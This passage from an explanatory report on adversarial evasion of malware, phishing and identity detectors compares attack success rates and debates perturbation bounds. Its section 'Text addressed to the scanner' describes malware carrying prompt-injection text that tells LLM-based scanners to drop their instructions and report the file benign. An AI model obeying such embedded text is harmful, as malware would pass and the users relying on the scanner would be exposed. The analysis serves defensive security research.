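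Later sources give both lower and higher figures for commercial products. *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023) summarises a study whose attack used the learning algorithm REINFORCE. Košťál and Jureček summarise two further attacks, AMG and MalwareTotal. The differences seem less erratic if one separates attacks that searched against the product itself from those that only transferred:

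| Attack | Evasion of research models | Evasion of commercial products | Searched against the product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAB-Malware | 74.4% and 97.7% | 32–48% | Yes |
| REINFORCE | 80% and 100% | 70% | Yes |
| MalwareTotal | 98.67% | 92.63% and 98.52% | Apparently |
| AMG | 53.84% | 2.31% on average | No |
| PhantomCall | 85–100% | 14–18% | No |

The studies used different products, samples and years, so the exact figures aren't comparable. Still, the highest rate among the attacks that merely transferred is well below the lowest among the others. Song and colleagues found the same contrast within their study. Examples transferred between the two research models in over 80% of cases, but between those models and commercial products in less than 7%. Success against a research model is therefore weak evidence that an attack will work on a commercial product, unless the attacker can also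 test samples on that product, which is often possible after buying a copy.

Commercial products probably resist transferred attacks because they use evidence that these attacks leave intact. Files altered by *PhantomCall* keep the original program's text strings, imported functions and nearly all its code. In April 2026, the study scanned 5,029 of these files with current versions of Bitdefender, Microsoft Defender and Norton. It attributes the low evasion rates partly to behavioural and cloud-based analysis, but the test scanned the files without running them, so the detection was mostly or entirely static.

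ClamAV, a free signature-based scanner, missed 74% of the same files. *PhantomCall* treats the difference as a measure of how much several layers help. But it does not report how many of the unmodified files each product missed. ClamAV may have missed many of them, and the 14% to 18% for the commercial products may also include files that they missed before modification.

Training an attack against one model can even make it less effective against others. AMG's trained program evaded commercial products in 2.31% of cases, whereas choosing the same kinds of edit at random succeeded in 11.65%. Košťál and Jureček report a similar result for an older attack, Gym-malware. A median of 54 of the 65 products on VirusTotal flagged the original files, compared with 26 after the trained program's edits and 16 after random edits. The trained programs may have learned edits that exploit quirks of the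 model they were trained against.

However, broken files could explain part of the Gym-malware result. When Song and colleagues applied Gym-malware's edits one at a time to a sample of 50 programs, only 37% of the altered files still behaved like the originals.

Most of these commercial figures also cover only the static scanner, and the 30 ransomware samples show why that matters. Besides the two products that blocked the samples when they ran, Song and colleagues tested a third, whose behavioural monitor missed all 30, and the programs encrypted the files and displayed their ransom demands. The online version of the same product, which relies heavily on cloud analysis, detected all 30.

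## How evasions of deployed detectors compare with the definition

The attacks on commercial products described so far took place in laboratories, where the researchers had the original file, the altered file and a record of every change. There is less evidence about attacks by criminals, because an investigator usually finds only the finished sample and has to infer whether an earlier version existed, what changed and why.

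In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or involved gradients. They then asked a well-known security company for data from a phishing detector in daily use.

### Phishing pages that left a detector uncertain

A phishing page imitates a trusted website to make visitors enter a password or card number. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) describe how one commercial detector handles such pages. Deep-learning models compare a page's appearance with stored websites of known brands. If the page is identical to a stored one, the detector treats it as benign. Otherwise, it blocks the page if the models' confidence score for brand imitation is high, and treats the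 page as an unrelated, harmless site if the score is low. Pages with intermediate scores go into a queue for human analysts. Blocking them automatically would cause too many false alarms, so visitors can still open them.

In July 2022 alone, the detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied was uncertain about some 9,000 samples. Most of them were unlike anything in the training data, so the detector's difficulty with them needs no further explanation. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small part of the rest and published 100 pages that seemed to use evasive tactics. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) lists how often each tactic occurred:

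| Tactic | Pages | Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company name in another style | 25 | Stretched logo | 11 |
| Blurry logo | 23 | Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Cropping | 20 | Background patterns | 8 |
| No company name | 16 | Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| No logo | 13 | Masking | 3 |
| Different logo | 12 | | |

The counts add up to 147, so some pages used more than one tactic. None of these tactics requires a gradient or any knowledge of machine learning, and Apruzzese and colleagues note that they have been around for decades.

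The phishing pages meet only part of the definition of an adversarial example. They still steal passwords, so their true label is "malicious", and they scored slightly below the blocking threshold, so the detector let visitors see them. But nobody has an original to compare them with. The original would have to be the same phishing page with, for example, a sharp logo, and the detector would have to have blocked it. The genuine bank or shop page doesn't qualify because it is benign. A researcher could test whether the blur made the difference by restoring the logo and scanning the page again.

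Even that test would not show whether the page's author blurred the logo to confuse a detector or simply copied a poor image. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* acknowledges that only the attacker could settle this. The changes also aren't small by any stated measure. Removing a logo alters thousands of pixels, and the attacker's limit is that the page must still convince a visitor.

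The samples are also limited as evidence about optimised attacks because they all came from the uncertain range. Biggio and colleagues advise an attacker to aim for a score well below the threshold, and a page that achieved this would have scored too low to reach the analysts' queue. The study is good evidence that simple tactics cause trouble for a working detector, but it is therefore weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones. On whether real attackers compute gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues say in their presentation, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

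*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, a much larger analysis, also found simple tactics. It used 451,000 real phishing sites, on which detectors with high accuracy on curated datasets did notably worse. Some attackers removed the logo, which leaves a logo-based detector with no brand to check the web address against. Others imitated harmless logos or attacked other steps in the detector's processing. Attacks on those other steps suggest that at least some attackers have a good idea of how such detectors work.

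A phishing page that evades the detector still has to fool a person. Draganovic and colleagues showed pages that had evaded the commercial detector to 126 people without telling them that the study was about phishing. Some well-made pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, while most people easily recognised others. A blurred logo may therefore help a page evade the detector but make the victim more likely to notice the fraud. They suggest that defenders should first fix the detector's errors on pages that also deceive people, since a visitor who notices the fraud can close the page.

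People who want to evade a detector may also find that relying on experience takes less effort than using an algorithm. In a 2021 competition to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, both relying only on their knowledge of the field. The winners were the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team was the first, so the query count left out the participants' time, which may have mattered more than the number of queries.

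### A face check, a malware scanner and an email filter

Vassilev and colleagues discuss three other well-known cases, of which only the first involves attacks in the wild. The American company ID.me verifies people's identities for government agencies, partly by comparing a person's face with a photograph. During the pandemic, fraudsters seeking unemployment benefits in other people's names tried to pass the face check with masks, deepfakes, and pictures or videos of someone else.

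For this check, "malicious" means that the person is an impostor. An impostor who puts on a mask is still an impostor, so the true label stays the same, and the deception is deliberate. The bare face could count as the original input if the check would have rejected it. But a photograph of another person replaces the input, and neither method makes a small change. A convincing mask might also fool a human clerk, so its success would not necessarily reveal a weakness specific to the model. The number of attempts also doesn't show how many succeeded.

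The other two are researchers' demonstrations. In 2019, researchers found that adding text from a harmless video game to a malicious program could make Cylance's machine-learning antivirus scanner accept the program. This fits the definition well because the scanner detected the original program, the added text did not run, and the researchers chose the text based on what they had learned about the model. However, the addition need not be small, so the case qualifies only if the constraint is that the program must keep working. The same text worked on many different programs, much like a backdoor trigger, although nobody had poisoned the scanner.

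The attack on the email-security company Proofpoint's filter was a transfer attack. The filter wrote scores into email headers, where recipients could read them. Researchers trained a surrogate model on these scores and used it to work out which content the real filter would score better, without access to the filter's code or weights. An ordinary malicious email can serve as the original, and the edited version keeps its true label if it still does what the sender wants. This case is the closest of these to the attacks in the research literature.

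### Text addressed to the scanner

Some defenders now ask a large language model to read a suspicious file and judge whether it is malicious. Attackers have responded by adding text meant for the model. The computer ignores this text when it runs the program, so the malware still works.

Researchers reported several such cases in 2025 and 2026:

- Check Point Research examined malware containing text that told the model to drop its earlier instructions and report that it had found no malware. Two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, ignored the text and carried on with their analysis.
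- Koi Security found a malicious package on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. It contained an unused piece of text assuring the reader that the code was legitimate. According to The Hacker News (2025), someone had uploaded the package in February 2024, and it had 18,988 downloads by December 2025.
- JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* describes a malicious file that began with a long passage of plain English addressed to the model. The code after it was a single line that decoded and ran a huge block of hidden text, which a model can recognise as suspicious without decoding it.
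- WinBuzzer's *PyPI Malware Wave Exposes Weak AI Malware Scanner Boundary* (2026) reports on three groups of malware samples, called Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma and Hades, with deceptive text in package files. One of them put it in a JavaScript comment, which a computer can skip but a language model may read.

These cases show that attackers are trying the method, but not that it works. Koi Security says it doesn't know whether the text has fooled any security tool. The package's long survival on npm isn't evidence that it did, since a package can stay online simply because nobody examines it closely. Check Point Research's test is the only one of the four cases with a reported outcome, and the attack failed. The test covered two models and one clumsily written text, so it is weak evidence of how better attempts would do or how weaker models would respond.

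The files would meet all four conditions for an adversarial example if a scanner flagged them without the text and passed them with it, provided that the stated constraint allows the addition. The Check Point sample fails the third condition for the two models tested, because they did not follow the text. For the other cases, nobody has published this comparison. The attackers' purpose is much clearer than in the phishing study, because a logo can become blurry by accident, while text addressed to a language model inside a malicious program is rarely accidental.

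Vassilev and colleagues would classify the technique as indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads while working for someone else. Their index lists evasion only under predictive AI, which includes classifiers, and indirect prompt injection only under generative AI, which includes language models. A language model that labels files as malicious or benign belongs to both groups because it is a generative model used as a classifier.

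"Evasion" refers to the result of the attack, a malicious file labeled benign, and "prompt injection" refers to the method. JFrog explains that the scanner's instructions and the suspicious file reach the model as one continuous text, and the model cannot reliably tell where one ends and the other begins. Adding keywords to a PDF changes the evidence a detector uses, whereas an injected instruction leaves that evidence in place and tries to change what the model does with it.

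Some texts combine false evidence with instructions. A comment that describes the program as an ordinary calendar tool is false evidence, which could also mislead a careful human analyst, while a comment that orders the model to answer "benign" is an instruction. The text in the npm package combined an instruction to forget what the model knew with a claim that the code had been tested. If a model accepted that claim but still followed its original instructions, the result would be evasion by false evidence more than prompt injection.

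The difference matters for defence. Training on more examples may teach a model to give less weight to reassuring comments, as adversarial training does for other detectors. The defender can also counter injected instructions by removing comments before the model reads the file, or by using a conventional classifier, which cannot follow instructions. Removing comments would not have helped against the npm package, because its text was part of the code. If the scanner can open other files or send messages, an injected instruction may also let the attacker misuse those abilities, whereas a perturbation against an ordinary detector can only change its score.

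Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than attacks on earlier classifiers. Part of this applies to scanners. The attacker can write almost any text of any length, most successful injections are handwritten, and automatic searches don't reliably find the worst case. A defender who trains on known injections has therefore covered only the known ones. Companies also update their models without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce. (Check Point Research named the exact version of GPT-4.1 that it used, which helps.)

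But the main difficulty Rando and colleagues find in defining success is that judging whether a chatbot's answer is harmful takes interpretation. That difficulty doesn't arise with a malware scanner, which either flags a malicious file or doesn't. They also note that the goal of a prompt injection is often clear and its success directly measurable. Unbounded attacks are already familiar in malware research, since malware writers could always add as much to a file as they liked.

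### Does anyone need a small perturbation?

None of these attackers had to keep the change small. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, had already made this the basis of a general criticism. They found that well over fifty papers on defences used much the same rules: the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only within a fixed distance. Many of these papers claimed to improve security, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real system whose attackers faced that limit. They proposed sorting attackers by what they actually have to preserve:

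| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A version that people can't distinguish from the original | No convincing example found |
| Any version that keeps the content | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match, cropped or filmed from a screen |
| Anything that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that must get past both a face-recognition camera and guards |
| Anything with the required content or function | Spam, or malware that still works |
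| Anything at all | A face shown to a stolen phone to unlock it |

Viewers of the pirated match don't mind a cropped picture, so the pirate has no reason to hide the cropping. Phishing pages must look genuine and collect the victim's data, so they belong in the third and fourth rows. Programs that contain text meant for a language model belong in the fourth row.

Gilmer and colleagues apply the criticism to malware. They find it implausible that malware authors would limit themselves to changing a few features, because malware authors care about the detector's features only when doing so helps them. Malware authors also may not start from an existing file. Gilmer and colleagues exempt some earlier work on spam, malware and network intrusion from the criticism, including a spam study that limited the number of changes but gave a realistic reason for the limit.

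They also ask whether an attacker would bother attacking the model at all. Researchers often motivate their work with the example of someone who subtly alters a stop sign to confuse a self-driving car, but knocking the sign over takes no expertise and works in any light. For a detector, the equivalent is what they call the test set attack, in which the attacker submits unaltered samples and hopes the detector misses one. If it misses 5% of malware, someone with 100 unrelated malicious programs can expect about five to pass. The programs that pass are not adversarial examples under the definition used here, but they are just as useful to the attacker.

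A defence can make it easier for unaltered malware to evade a detector. Sec-SVM, the hardened Android detector, caught less of it than the ordinary version did. Gilmer and colleagues argue that such a loss should count against a defence unless its designers can explain why the attackers they expect justify it.

Gilmer and colleagues also showed that a defence against small changes may give little protection against larger ones. The best defence at the time for images of handwritten digits had withstood many attacks that changed each pixel by no more than a fixed amount. When they changed only the background, leaving the digits easy to read, the defended network misclassified every altered image. A second attack drew a random line across the image, without any knowledge of the model, and needed a median of six queries to cause an error.

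### What a bounded test can measure

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with part of it. In a separate subsection, he argues that the overall number of possible errors matters less for security than whether attackers can easily find an error, repeat it and use it against other models. The text that fooled Cylance's scanner illustrates his point. Ordinary test files would rarely contain it, so it would barely affect the measured error rate, but an attacker who knew the text could add it to many malicious programs.

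Goodfellow suggests choosing a defence by how often attackers are likely to be present. Suppose detector A misses 10% of unaltered malware and 90% of malware altered to evade detection, while detector B misses 30% and 50%. If a share p of the malware is altered, A misses 10 + 80p percent and B misses 30 + 20p percent. These rates are equal at p = 1/3, so B is better only if more than a third of the malware is altered. In an image experiment he cites, one defence was worthwhile if the attacker was present at least 7.1% of the time, and another was never the best choice.

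Supporters of bounded tests also value them as a way to measure progress. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives defence against real attackers as one reason to study robustness, and also describes robustness as a measure of progress separate from ordinary accuracy. Models that outperform people on normal inputs can do worse than random guessing on perturbed ones, which shows a difference between human and machine perception whether or not any attacker exploits it. With a fixed perturbation budget, researchers can compare two defences under the same conditions and notice implausible results, such as a defence that seems to do better against an attacker who knows more.

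Rando and colleagues call robustness to small image perturbations necessary but not sufficient for security. It is necessary if attackers can make those perturbations, as they usually can with a digital image. It may not be necessary for malware detectors, because a feature vector that evades the detector may not correspond to any working program. A test that limits the attacker's changes to malware is more informative if the limit reflects a real constraint, such as being able to add content but not remove it.

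The evidence on what real attackers do favours Gilmer and colleagues. Apart from the researchers' demonstrations, every case above involves changes that a person could see, or text with no length limit. Goodfellow and colleagues had meant the bounded problem as a toy problem whose solutions would carry over to others, but by 2018 the best defences seemed to protect only against the kind of change they were trained on. Rando and colleagues add that even the toy problem remains largely unsolved. They take this as a reason to keep working on well-defined problems, since researchers who can't solve those have little chance with vaguer ones, but they ask that papers state whether they aim at real security or scientific understanding.

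The evidence that real attackers don't use gradients is weaker than the frequent repetition of that claim suggests. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, states that there is no concrete evidence of any real attacker using gradients to evade detection, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and adds no new investigation. It does give reasons to expect that attackers don't use gradients against network detectors: outsiders can't see the model, the system isn't built to answer their queries, and the features constrain one another. Attackers can make simple changes to network traffic without knowing anything about the model.

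An attacker who cannot compute a detector's gradients may still find the weaknesses that gradients reveal. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps the best one at each step. This attacker searches for the same errors, but without a gradient to help find the bytes that matter most. Whether researchers used a gradient to find a weakness therefore matters less than whether the altered file still works and whether someone without their access could have found the same weakness.
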